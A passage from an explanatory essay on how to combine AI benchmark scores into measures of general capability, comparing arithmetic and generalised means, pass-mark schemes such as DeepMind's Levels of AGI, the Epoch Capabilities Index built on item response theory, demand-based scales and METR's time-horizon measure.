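GPT-5 is now well over a year old, and its scores are useful mainly for showing how the rules behave. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the 2026 models seem to have no published scores. Todd expected GPT-5.4, running as an agent, to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. He also guessed that 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

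The total is an average in which no domain can contribute more than ten points, so a system that is a thousand times better than people at mathematics gets the same ten as one that merely has all the required skills. A system can reach 100% only with full marks in every domain, which a rule based on the weakest domain would also require. Below 100%, the average is more lenient than that rule, because strong domains can make up for a weak one. A system can score 90% while failing one domain completely, or 95%, the level for which Khoja has published a forecast, with half marks in one domain.

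### The generalised mean

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the use of an average on the way up. A system could look general, he argues, while failing entirely at something essential such as memory. He proposes to replace the average with a family of formulas called the generalised mean, which has a dial, p, for how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With n domains and scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is:

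M(p) = ( (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n )^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of the scores' reciprocals. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score in the profile.

Take the hypothetical system from the first section, which is at the 95th percentile of experts in nine domains and the 10th in the other. Its arithmetic mean is 86.5, its geometric mean about 76, its harmonic mean about 51, and its minimum 10. With a threshold of 50, the system passes under three of the four rules, though only just under the harmonic mean. (Economists use the same formula to describe how inputs combine into output, which matters for definitions of AGI based on growth.)

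Fourati calculates the generalised mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results, which amounts to measuring the area under a curve. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. He used a version of the domain scores that gives GPT-5 a total of 58%, one point higher than in the table above, but this makes little difference.

He argues for the stricter measure because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, and because a poor working memory limits a person's reasoning. Engineers likewise find that a complex system's weakest component can limit the whole. Khoja and Hiscott seem to agree with at least part of this, since they write that a full system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link".

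Abilities go together in people, but this evidence doesn't transfer easily to machines. GPT-5, for example, scored zero for memory storage and full marks for mathematics. Intelligence tests for people also add up subtest scores, so the psychologists whose theory Fourati relies on use a compensatory rule, in which high scores offset low ones. The engineering analogy is better, but a weak component limits a machine only when the work depends on it. For example, a model that retains nothing between sessions can still finish a proof within a single session.

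### What one zero does

Zero scores are a practical problem for the generalised mean. If any domain scores zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the other scores are, and the harmonic mean is undefined because it requires dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. The choice of this constant largely determines the result.

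GPT-5's geometric mean on the 57-point profile is about 15% when Fourati's constant replaces the zero and about 39% when 1% of full marks replaces it, although both constants mean "practically no ability". The same substitution raises Fourati's own area measure from 24% to about 36%. With ten domains, each tenfold increase in the constant multiplies the geometric mean by about 1.26, and no value of the constant is a natural choice.

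The measurements can't settle the matter either, because the published scores are in whole points out of ten. If they were rounded, a 0 could mean anything up to half a point, or 5% of the domain, and the geometric mean could be anywhere between 0% and 45%.

The constant also affects how much progress there seems to have been between the two models:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 as a multiple of GPT-4 |
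|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 57% | 2 |
| Geometric mean, zeros counted as 1% | 9% | 39% | 4 |
| Geometric mean, zeros counted as one millionth | 0.2% | 15% | 66 |
| Harmonic mean, zeros counted as 1% | 2.4% | 8.5% | 3.6 |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% | none |

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains and GPT-5 in one. Under the second geometric rule, almost all the apparent progress comes from three domains rising above zero, and the amount each adds depends on the constant. Under the minimum rule, the score stayed at zero over the two years in which the average doubled. Extending these trends would give forecasts ranging from a fairly early date to no date, depending on the rule.

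Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage score rises from 0% to 30% while every other score stays the same. The arithmetic mean rises three points, to 60%. The geometric mean jumps from about 15% to 54%, and the area measure rises to about the same level. He takes this as a sign that fixing the weakest ability gives disproportionate gains. Some of the jump may reflect that, but much of it comes from no longer using an artificial millionth in place of the zero.

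A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would have an arithmetic mean of 90% but score only about 38% on Fourati's measure. A system with 40% in every domain would score 40% and so rank higher. Some employers might prefer the even system, but most people with a hard problem to solve would want the uneven one.

The generalised mean works much better when no score is close to zero, as Fourati's second example shows. He applied his measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks, and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of four models from 2025, scored 67%. Its arithmetic mean on the same benchmarks is 72%, so the strict and lenient measures give similar results.

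The rule can still change which model comes out ahead. On those benchmarks, GPT-5.1 had a slightly higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58% against 57%), but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a higher geometric mean (about 42% against 40%). Most of the reversal comes from a test of whether a model can find things on a computer screen, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. This time the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary constant. The test matters to someone who wants an assistant to operate a computer, but someone who wants help with chemistry questions can ignore it.

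Fourati also points out that his figure of 24% for GPT-5 is closer than 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult puzzle test on which versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of human-level ability are different quantities. The best models now score about 95% on the same puzzles, and they would be almost fully general if those scores measured general ability.

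He also warns that 24% is probably too high, because the ten domain scores are themselves averages. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has five parts. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's beliefs, half marks for induction, and nothing for adapting to unstated rules. The weighted average of these scores is 70%, while their weighted geometric mean with Fourati's constant is 19%. Results under strict rules also depend on how finely a forecaster divides the domains, because having more parts makes it more likely that one scores zero. An average doesn't have this problem, provided that the parts' combined weight equals that of the whole domain.

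### Thresholds and counts

Instead of averaging, a forecaster can set a pass mark for each task and count the passes. The most influential scheme of this kind is Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, revised in September 2025. It grades a system by performance, meaning how well it does a task, and by generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. There are five levels of performance above no AI at all:

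| Level | Performance on a task |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Any of these ranks can apply to a narrow system, which does a clearly defined task, or to a general one, which does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, counts as superhuman but narrow. Systems are compared only with people who have the relevant skill, such as fluent, literate adults for English writing. Autonomy is rated on a separate scale, because a highly capable system might still work only when a person asks it to. The 2025 revision puts the language models of 2023 at "Emerging AGI" and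 says that no public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level that Morris and colleagues think best matches most earlier definitions.

In Morris and colleagues' scheme, a system counts as Competent AGI if it reaches the 50th percentile on "most" cognitive tasks. They don't fix the share, but they expect it to be very high and probably not 100%, since people are uneven too. They also write that a system that passes the majority of a future AGI benchmark can be assumed to have the corresponding generality for practical purposes, and that showing a system is *not* an AGI at some level only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't. These standards differ widely. A system that passed 150 of a benchmark's 200 tasks would meet a simple majority requirement, fall 30 tasks short of a 90% requirement, and could be disqualified under the last standard by any of the 50 failed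 tasks that people can typically do.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, likewise finds that the scheme sets no single threshold and lets the laboratory choose and revise the benchmarks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object instead to classing every system as either "narrow" or "general". In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose five grades of generality. More grades would better describe the systems in between, but someone would still have to decide which grade counts as AGI.

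Pass marks prevent an outstanding result in one domain from hiding a failure in another. But they ignore how far a system is from the mark, so one at the 51st percentile gets the same credit as one at the 99th, and one that narrowly fails a task looks the same as one that can't begin it. A forecaster who counts only passes may therefore see no change for a year and then several passes at once, as tasks that were just below the mark cross it together.

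*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets the threshold at eight tasks out of ten. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do at least that many by the end of 2027. Marcus, the sceptic, will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. They agreed that eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They expect ordinary adults to be able to do four of the tasks: follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; and learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours. Two tasks need an expert: writing legal briefs without made-up cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four need people at the top of their fields: writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays, making Nobel-quality discoveries,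 and converting written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The bet excludes a collection of ten unrelated systems, although it allows some tailoring. A panel of judges decides the outcome, with a rough limit of a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. The bet tests whether the tasks are technically feasible, so a system doesn't fail just because nobody saw a commercial reason to try a task.

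The rule allows a system to fail any two tasks. Only six of the tasks are below the elite level, so a system has to manage at least two of the elite ones to reach eight. But it could also qualify without being able to follow a film or a novel, abilities that general intelligence would seem to include. The individual tasks are strict, though. In the film task, for example, the system has to follow the plot, know when to laugh, give a summary without spoilers and invent nothing, so one fabricated scene could make it fail.

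GPT-6 Astra's results on the games of ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to one of the ten tasks, learning new video games, and OpenAI's use of it to formalise a proposed proof is relevant to another, formalising mathematics. For the mathematics task, however, a clarification to the bet suggests a test of 20 papers from different areas with no failures allowed. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the puzzle results impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected the model to do best where answers can be verified. If he is right, the tasks involving code and proofs should be among the first of the ten that AI completes, and writing prize-winning books among the last. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he had predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

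The strictest rule requires a system to pass in every domain. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) divides ability into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, takes a system's worst result on the sets of tests within each family, and sets a separate threshold for each family. A system reaches a level only when it meets every threshold. The ten-faculty framework of Burnell and colleagues also leans toward requiring a pass in every domain.

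Requiring a system to pass in every domain rewards breadth and makes the verdict hard to dispute, but it is very sensitive to measurement error. Suppose a system is good enough in all ten domains, but each test has a 10% chance of failing it by accident. If the errors are independent, the system has only a 35% chance of passing all ten tests, compared with a 93% chance of passing at least eight. Under the strict rule, adding a domain can never help a system and may hurt it, so a critic could postpone the forecast date by lengthening the list.

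### Who chooses the weights

Equal weighting is also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain 10% to favour breadth, a reasonable aim, but other weights are just as easy to defend. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. If those three domains counted double and the others shared the remaining weight, it would score 74%. If the three counted half as much and the others again shared the rest, it would score a little under 49%.

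Planning, the ability to devise a sequence of actions to reach a goal, makes up a tenth of the on-the-spot reasoning domain, so it counts for one point out of the hundred. Moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately makes up a tenth of the speed domain, so it also counts for one point. Anyone interested in whether AI can run a company or a laboratory would want to give planning far more weight. Although the ten domains have equal weight, the weight of each ability depends on how the theory groups abilities together.

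Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing weights by hand. In 2007, as Todd recounts, they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate and that gives rewards within a fixed limit. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to receive there. K(μ) measures how complicated the environment is by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs a program ten bits longer than another counts for 1/1,024 as much.

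This measure includes all possible tasks, so there is no list of tasks to dispute. It is still an average, however, and a fully compensatory one, meaning that high scores in some environments can make up for low scores in others. Simple environments get most of the weight, and an office, with its colleagues, customs and half-explained requests, is complex. An agent that mastered many small abstract games could therefore outscore one that could hold down a job. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure length, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. Researchers have built approximations, such as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which the AGI Society describes as measuring how agents adapt across automatically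 generated interactive environments.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no set of weights can be neutral. In his framework, a system is general only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution that determines how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, memory and computing. In his view, a claim that a system is AGI is undefined, and so neither true nor false, if it specifies none of these. On this account, Legg and Hutter also chose a distribution, one that favours simple environments.

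Majumdar summarises performance over a distribution either by the average or by the highest standard that the system meets on all but a small share δ of the tasks. Varying δ puts most of the threshold rules on one scale. Setting it to zero gives the weakest domain, while "most tasks" allows a larger δ. If its ten domains are weighted equally, the highest standard GPT-5 meets is 0% in all ten, 30% in nine, 40% in eight and 60% in five. Changing the rule from "all" to "eight of ten" therefore raises the result by 40 points, an increase that would otherwise take a great deal of real progress.

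He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can destroy a system's generality. That is true of a system exactly on the threshold, as it would be with any pass mark, but a system well above the threshold will still count as general after a small change in the mix of tasks. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a tenth of the tasks are replaced, the average can fall by at most 0.1. The claim is more worrying when "small" means that each task changes slightly. Rewording a question or moving an object in a picture leaves a task nearly the same for people, but Humanity's First Exam showed that such variants do cause models to make mistakes. A forecaster can deal with that only by testing systems on many versions of each task, not by choosing better weights.

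### Matching the rule to the purpose

Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, suggests that a system's best performance matters most when a single success is enough, as in scientific work where answers are easy to check, and its worst matters most when a single failure can be catastrophic. His example of the second case is a chatbot that talks to millions of people and triggers psychosis in one of them.

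Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving an open conjecture on each attempt, and its attempts are independent. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one proof is over 99%. The 495 or so failures waste only computing time, provided that a computer can check the proofs. By the same arithmetic, a model that prescribes the correct dose of a drug 99% of the time has an over 99% chance of prescribing at least one wrong dose to 500 patients. Neither the mathematician nor the hospital should judge the model by its average, because the mathematician needs only one correct proof and the hospital needs every dose to be correct.

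An average is the right summary when tasks are separate and each success is worth something by itself. For example, a translation agency with 10,000 unconnected documents cares about how many are translated well, because a bad translation of a menu does not make a good translation of a contract less useful. Its average should weight each kind of document by how often it arrives.

A high average can hide a low completion rate when a task needs several abilities in sequence. If an AI agent succeeds 95% of the time at each of nine steps and 10% of the time at the tenth, its average is 86.5%, but it completes the whole sequence only about 6% of the time. If a person takes over the tenth step and succeeds 95% of the time, the pair finishes about 60% of the time. Coey argues that AI can therefore be very valuable long before its worst performance reaches human level, provided that somebody can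 separate the steps it does badly and give them to people. Many jobs are hard to divide this way. When nobody can tell in advance which steps the AI will do badly, people stop trusting it with the job. Companies, however, have a strong incentive to reorganise work so that it is easier to divide.

Coey points out that, for preparedness, judging AI by its weakest domain is close to the opposite of caution, though people often consider it cautious because it avoids declaring too early that AI has surpassed humans. By the time an uneven system's worst ability reaches human level, its average and best abilities will be far beyond it. A government worried about AI-designed weapons therefore needs to watch for the first dangerous strength, and gains nothing by waiting for the system's unrelated weaknesses to disappear. Morris and colleagues note that the order in which a system gains abilities also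 matters, since one that learned chemical engineering well before ethical reasoning might be dangerous. Which rule is more cautious depends on which mistake would be worse, and a hospital or an airline deciding whether to leave a system unsupervised has good reason to be strict about the weakest relevant ability.

If the rule depends on the purpose, there is no single answer to when AI will surpass human intelligence. Fourati concedes that no one number, including his own, can fully capture general intelligence. Some readers will reasonably find this evasive, since a forecaster who can switch rules after seeing the results can always claim to have been right. Coey observes that people who stress AI's worst results tend to be sceptical about its abilities overall, while those who stress its best tend to be enthusiastic, which suggests that people sometimes choose the rule that gives the conclusion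 they prefer.

For any profile without zeros, the generalised mean never falls as p rises, so the minimum, harmonic mean, geometric mean, arithmetic mean and maximum come in ascending order, with ties possible. If the threshold is the same and scores only go up, the best domain therefore crosses first, followed by the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, and then the weakest domain. All these rules agree on a system that is below the human threshold in every domain or above it in every domain. They can disagree only between the first crossing and the last, and a forecaster can estimate dates for both.

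Within that period, the rule has to depend on the purpose of the forecast, and forecasters should choose it in advance. Marcus and Brundage set their ten tasks, the threshold of eight and the method of judging three years before the deadline. Others may think the threshold should be seven or ten, but neither man can now change it to suit the result.

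## Single capability scores estimated from many benchmarks

Averages, pass marks and minimums all need a model's scores on every benchmark, and most models have only some of them. Developers test a new model on current benchmarks and skip those that earlier models had already solved, so two models released three years apart may have no test in common. Testing agencies use a statistical method called item response theory to compare pupils who sat different exams, and it also works for AI systems. It gives each model a single score and weights each benchmark using the data instead of someone's judgement.

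### Item response theory

Bezirhan, Foy and von Davier (2023), in *PIRLS 2021 Achievement Scaling Methodology*, explain how the theory serves an international reading test for schoolchildren. It treats a result as depending on two things that nobody can observe directly: the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the test. For AI, the test-taker is a model and the test is a benchmark. If the model has ability C and the benchmark has difficulty D and steepness α, then:

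expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. As ability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0%, climbs fastest in the middle and flattens again near 100%, where the benchmark is saturated. The steeper the curve, the less extra ability a model needs to go from a score near 0% to one near 100%.

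Suppose there are two benchmarks, an easy one and a hard one, each with a steepness of 0.1. Model A was tested only on the easy one and scored 73%, which on this curve means its ability is 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Model B was tested on both. It scored 88% on the easy one, which puts it 20 points above that benchmark, and 50% on the hard one, which puts it level with that benchmark, so the hard benchmark must be 20 points harder. Model C was tested only on the hard one and scored 73%, so its ability is 10 points above the hard benchmark and 30 above the easy one. C is therefore 20 points ahead of A. A and C have no benchmark in common, so they can be compared only because B was tested on both.

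With real data, the steepness is also unknown and the scores contain noise, so the values can't be found in a single calculation. Instead, a program adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses together until the predicted scores match the actual ones as closely as possible. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, which covered just under a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs.

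Benchmark results can't determine where the capability scale starts or how large its units are. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every steepness. Researchers therefore have to fix two points by convention, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

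Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the best-known index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combined 41 benchmarks by mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula above and sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 to GPT-5. The scale has no maximum.

The index first used Ho and colleagues' method, which finds the single best-fitting set of values. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes its successor, which estimates a range of plausible values for each model. The published score is the average of that range. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end give little information about the model's ability.

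Steepness varies a great deal between benchmarks. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have the same difficulty, 145.4. A model needs about 35 more points of ability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a steepness of 0.08, but only 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a steepness of 0.21. The ARC-AGI puzzles are therefore better at separating models close to 145, but they stop being useful at a lower ability. At an ability of 174, the formula predicts 99.8% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML.

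The best models are now roughly at that level. Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in its newsletter of 11 November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released soon afterwards, scores about the same. Epoch AI calculated that the record among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rose by 14 points a year between September 2024 and 1 September 2026. The trend among earlier models was 6 points a year.

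The same calculation projected a record of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range from about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore at the top of the range and about five months ahead of the trend. Some of this lead may come from changes in the scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported 166 for GPT-6 Astra, but the November newsletter gave it 169. This is probably because Epoch AI estimates all the models together, so new results can change old scores. A forecaster should compare scores only from the same edition of the index, because three points equal two or three months of progress.

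### What a point means

As Epoch AI warns, a score means nothing by itself, and only differences between models are informative. A difference is easier to interpret when compared with a familiar one, such as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, and GPT-5, released 29 months later, scores 150. Fable 5.2 improved on GPT-5 by the same 24 points in 15 months.

Another way is to convert points into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long skilled people take. When the index began, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. If that still held, a gain of 14 points a year would make the time horizon about seven times longer each year. Ho and colleagues found that, among models with both measures, their version of the index accounted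 for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark.

Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection is correct, because one could replace every ability and difficulty with 2 raised to a fifth of its value and adjust the curve that converts them into predicted scores. Every predicted score would stay the same, so the benchmark results would fit both scales equally well, but steady progress of 14 points a year would become a sevenfold increase each year.

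This harms forecasts less than it may seem to. The record score on Epoch AI's scale has risen in nearly a straight line for two years, which is a practical reason to extrapolate on that scale. But the trend is no reason to think that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in anything else, such as the models' usefulness.

### Whether one number is enough

A single score is justified because models that do better on one benchmark also tend to do better on the others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

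These correlations partly reflect the passage of time, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test. Epoch AI says that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will tend to show higher correlations for this reason. The correlations are probably weaker among models released within a few months of each other, which is the comparison that matters more to someone choosing among current models.

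Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the same question with principal-component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation among models as possible. It then finds further sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, that account for as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, ranging among the benchmarks that mattered most from 0.30 for graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so a model scores high on this component by doing well across the benchmarks.

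The second component was only slightly larger than those Epoch AI got from random data of the same shape. It had positive weights for office tasks and operating a computer, and negative weights for video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the author identified this pattern with Claude. The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's. Epoch AI regards the remaining components as consistent with noise.

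(One step in the method probably favours a single factor. Most models had not taken every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled in the missing scores from the five most similar models, which makes models look more like one another than they may be.)

Other studies disagree about the number of factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) looked for a small set of shared dimensions behind the results of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* reports that in 2023 Burnell and co-authors found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Factor analysis can reveal the structure of ability only if the tests cover most of the relevant abilities, and psychologists needed decades to assemble such tests for people.

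People's test scores also have a general factor, which is at the top of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy. Charles Spearman proposed it in 1904, and by the usual textbook estimate it accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in a varied set of tests. Epoch AI's "about half" is a similar share but measures something different, because psychologists generally compare people of the same age, while the AI figure mixes models from several generations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that in psychology "general intelligence" refers to the correlations between abilities, whereas people who discuss AGI usually mean the number of things a system can do. A set of models could therefore show a perfect general factor even if none of them could do most jobs.

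The cause of the correlations matters more to a forecaster than their size. Epoch AI describes two possible causes, which would produce almost the same benchmark results. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for the work on each.

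The Claude component is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. The gap has since narrowed. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) puts the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 within a point of their general scores. This could be due to extra work on mathematics or to a deep ability catching up, so it doesn't settle the matter either. A forecaster can expect today's weak domains to improve along with the index in a deep world, but in a contingent one a domain improves only if somebody has a reason to invest in it, and it could stay weak for years while the index climbs.

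### Why the index has no human level

Epoch AI marks no human level on its scale, and adding one is difficult. One can calculate the ability implied by a person's score on the ARC-AGI puzzles from the puzzles' published difficulty and steepness. The table uses the human scores given earlier for ARC-AGI-1, and its last column shows when Epoch AI's trend line for the best models reaches each implied ability.

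| Human baseline | Score | Implied index value | Trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 64.2% | 148 | June 2025 |
| First individual tester | 97% | 162 | June 2026 |
| Second individual tester | 98% | 164 | July 2026 |
| The two testers together | 100% | 178 | August 2027 |

The calculation works reasonably well for models. Gemini 3 Pro's 75% on the puzzles implies 151, and its actual score on the index is 153. For people, the calculation gives dates more than two years apart, even from a single benchmark. The last row is also somewhat artificial, because a perfect score implies infinite ability. Epoch AI's method counts 100% as 99.9%, and counting it as 99.99% would raise the pair to 189.

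An average adult has no single position on the scale, because the index assumes a pattern of strengths that language models share and people don't. Most adults would do little better than guess on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions written for people with doctorates, and this would place the average person below GPT-4. The puzzles place the same person above o3, a model released two years after GPT-4.

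The difficulties have the same limitation, since they come entirely from the models' results. Suppose Epoch AI added a benchmark of children's jigsaw puzzles on which every model did badly. The program would assign the jigsaws a high difficulty, perhaps close to that of research mathematics, and the models' scores would hardly change. The index therefore doesn't show a weakness that all the models share, even on a task that a seven-year-old can do.

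Weaknesses that only some models have are easier to find. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulty and steepness of every benchmark fixed and re-estimates a model's ability from the benchmarks in one field. By Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 in software engineering, so it is two points behind Astra overall but three points ahead in the field where many customers would use it. The general index treats these differences as noise around a single ability. Results in other fields can compensate for an unexpectedly bad result in one, so it lowers the overall score only a little.

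Astra's scores in its best and worst fields differ by six points, or about five months of progress, so the model looks fairly even compared with other language models. The scores don't measure it against people, so they can't show that Astra has surpassed human mathematicians or programmers, or that its lead over mathematicians is five months larger.

The same reasoning applies to the general factor. Suppose AI's scores in mathematics and project management are always equal and rise by 14 points a year, while good professionals would score 150 in mathematics and 190 in project management. The two abilities would be perfectly correlated, but AI would still pass the project managers almost three years after the mathematicians. A strong shared factor does suggest that faster general progress would bring both dates forward, but it doesn't determine how far apart they are.

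The index also covers only benchmarks scored between 0 and 1, so it leaves out tests that rank models by head-to-head votes and most of what people do at work. Developers can train towards well-known benchmarks, which Epoch AI thinks may inflate the scores of some models, particularly those with public weights. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

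### Rating tasks by what they demand

Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and co-authors use several scales instead of one, and define difficulty without reference to the models' results. Their *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses 18 written rubrics, each describing what makes a task demand more or less of something. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the rubrics to choose smaller sets of test questions, lists most of the 18. Those listed include attention, logical and quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning, understanding other minds, knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, and separate scales for several kinds of knowledge.

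A language model, GPT-4o, reads each question and rates its demands from 0 to 5 on every scale. A question about the train times between two cities might get a 2 for quantitative reasoning and a 0 for natural science. The researchers then look at which questions a system answers correctly and estimate its ability on each scale, which gives a profile of 18 levels. They also build a separate program, called an assessor, that uses a new question's demands to predict whether the system will answer it correctly.

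Zhou and colleagues report high predictive power for questions the assessor has not seen, including those from new tasks and benchmarks. An overall benchmark score has little such power, since a score of 80% doesn't show which fifth of the questions a model will fail. A demand profile can at least indicate that the failures are likely to be questions that need, say, a 4 in spatial reasoning, which is closer to what an employer needs to know before giving a model a particular task.

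The method also handles the jigsaws better because the rubrics set the difficulty. If every model fails a jigsaw that the rubric rates as easy, the models' estimated spatial ability falls and the puzzle's difficulty rating stays the same. The levels don't depend on who takes the test, so in principle people and AI systems could have profiles on the same scales. Percentiles don't allow this because they change with the sample of people.

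The capability scores depend heavily on the difficulty ratings. Having GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rate the tasks saves a great deal of human labour, but it may misjudge demands that it handles badly itself. The scales are meant never to saturate, yet ratings that stop at 5 can't distinguish a hard olympiad problem from an open conjecture if both receive the maximum. Recent models have reached that range in mathematics.

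A forecaster who uses demand scales can skip the overall score and work with the 18 separate scores. This involves rating the demands of a particular job's tasks, such as a tax adviser's, and estimating when systems will reach the required level on every scale those tasks use. The estimate needs a trend for each scale, which a profile from a single date doesn't provide. The index has nearly four years of comparable scores for well over a hundred models, but it provides no way to tell which of an adviser's tasks a score of 174 would cover.

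## Coding as a stand-in for general ability

Some forecasters track only software instead of combining results across domains, because they expect progress in software to lead to progress in the others. They argue that once AI can write all the code an AI company needs, it will speed up AI research, and faster research will remove AI's remaining weaknesses. Forecasters who accept this argument don't have to decide how much skills like poetry or project management should count, or what score is good enough in each, but they still need a good measure of coding ability and a reason to think the later steps will follow.

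### Timing people and fitting a curve

The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed because it was hard to tell from a benchmark score what a model could do in practice.

METR starts with people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can mark. In the original study they earned extra for speed or success. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, according to the blog post *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then attempts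 every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p(t) is the agent's chance of completing it, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the S-shaped curve of item response theory again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

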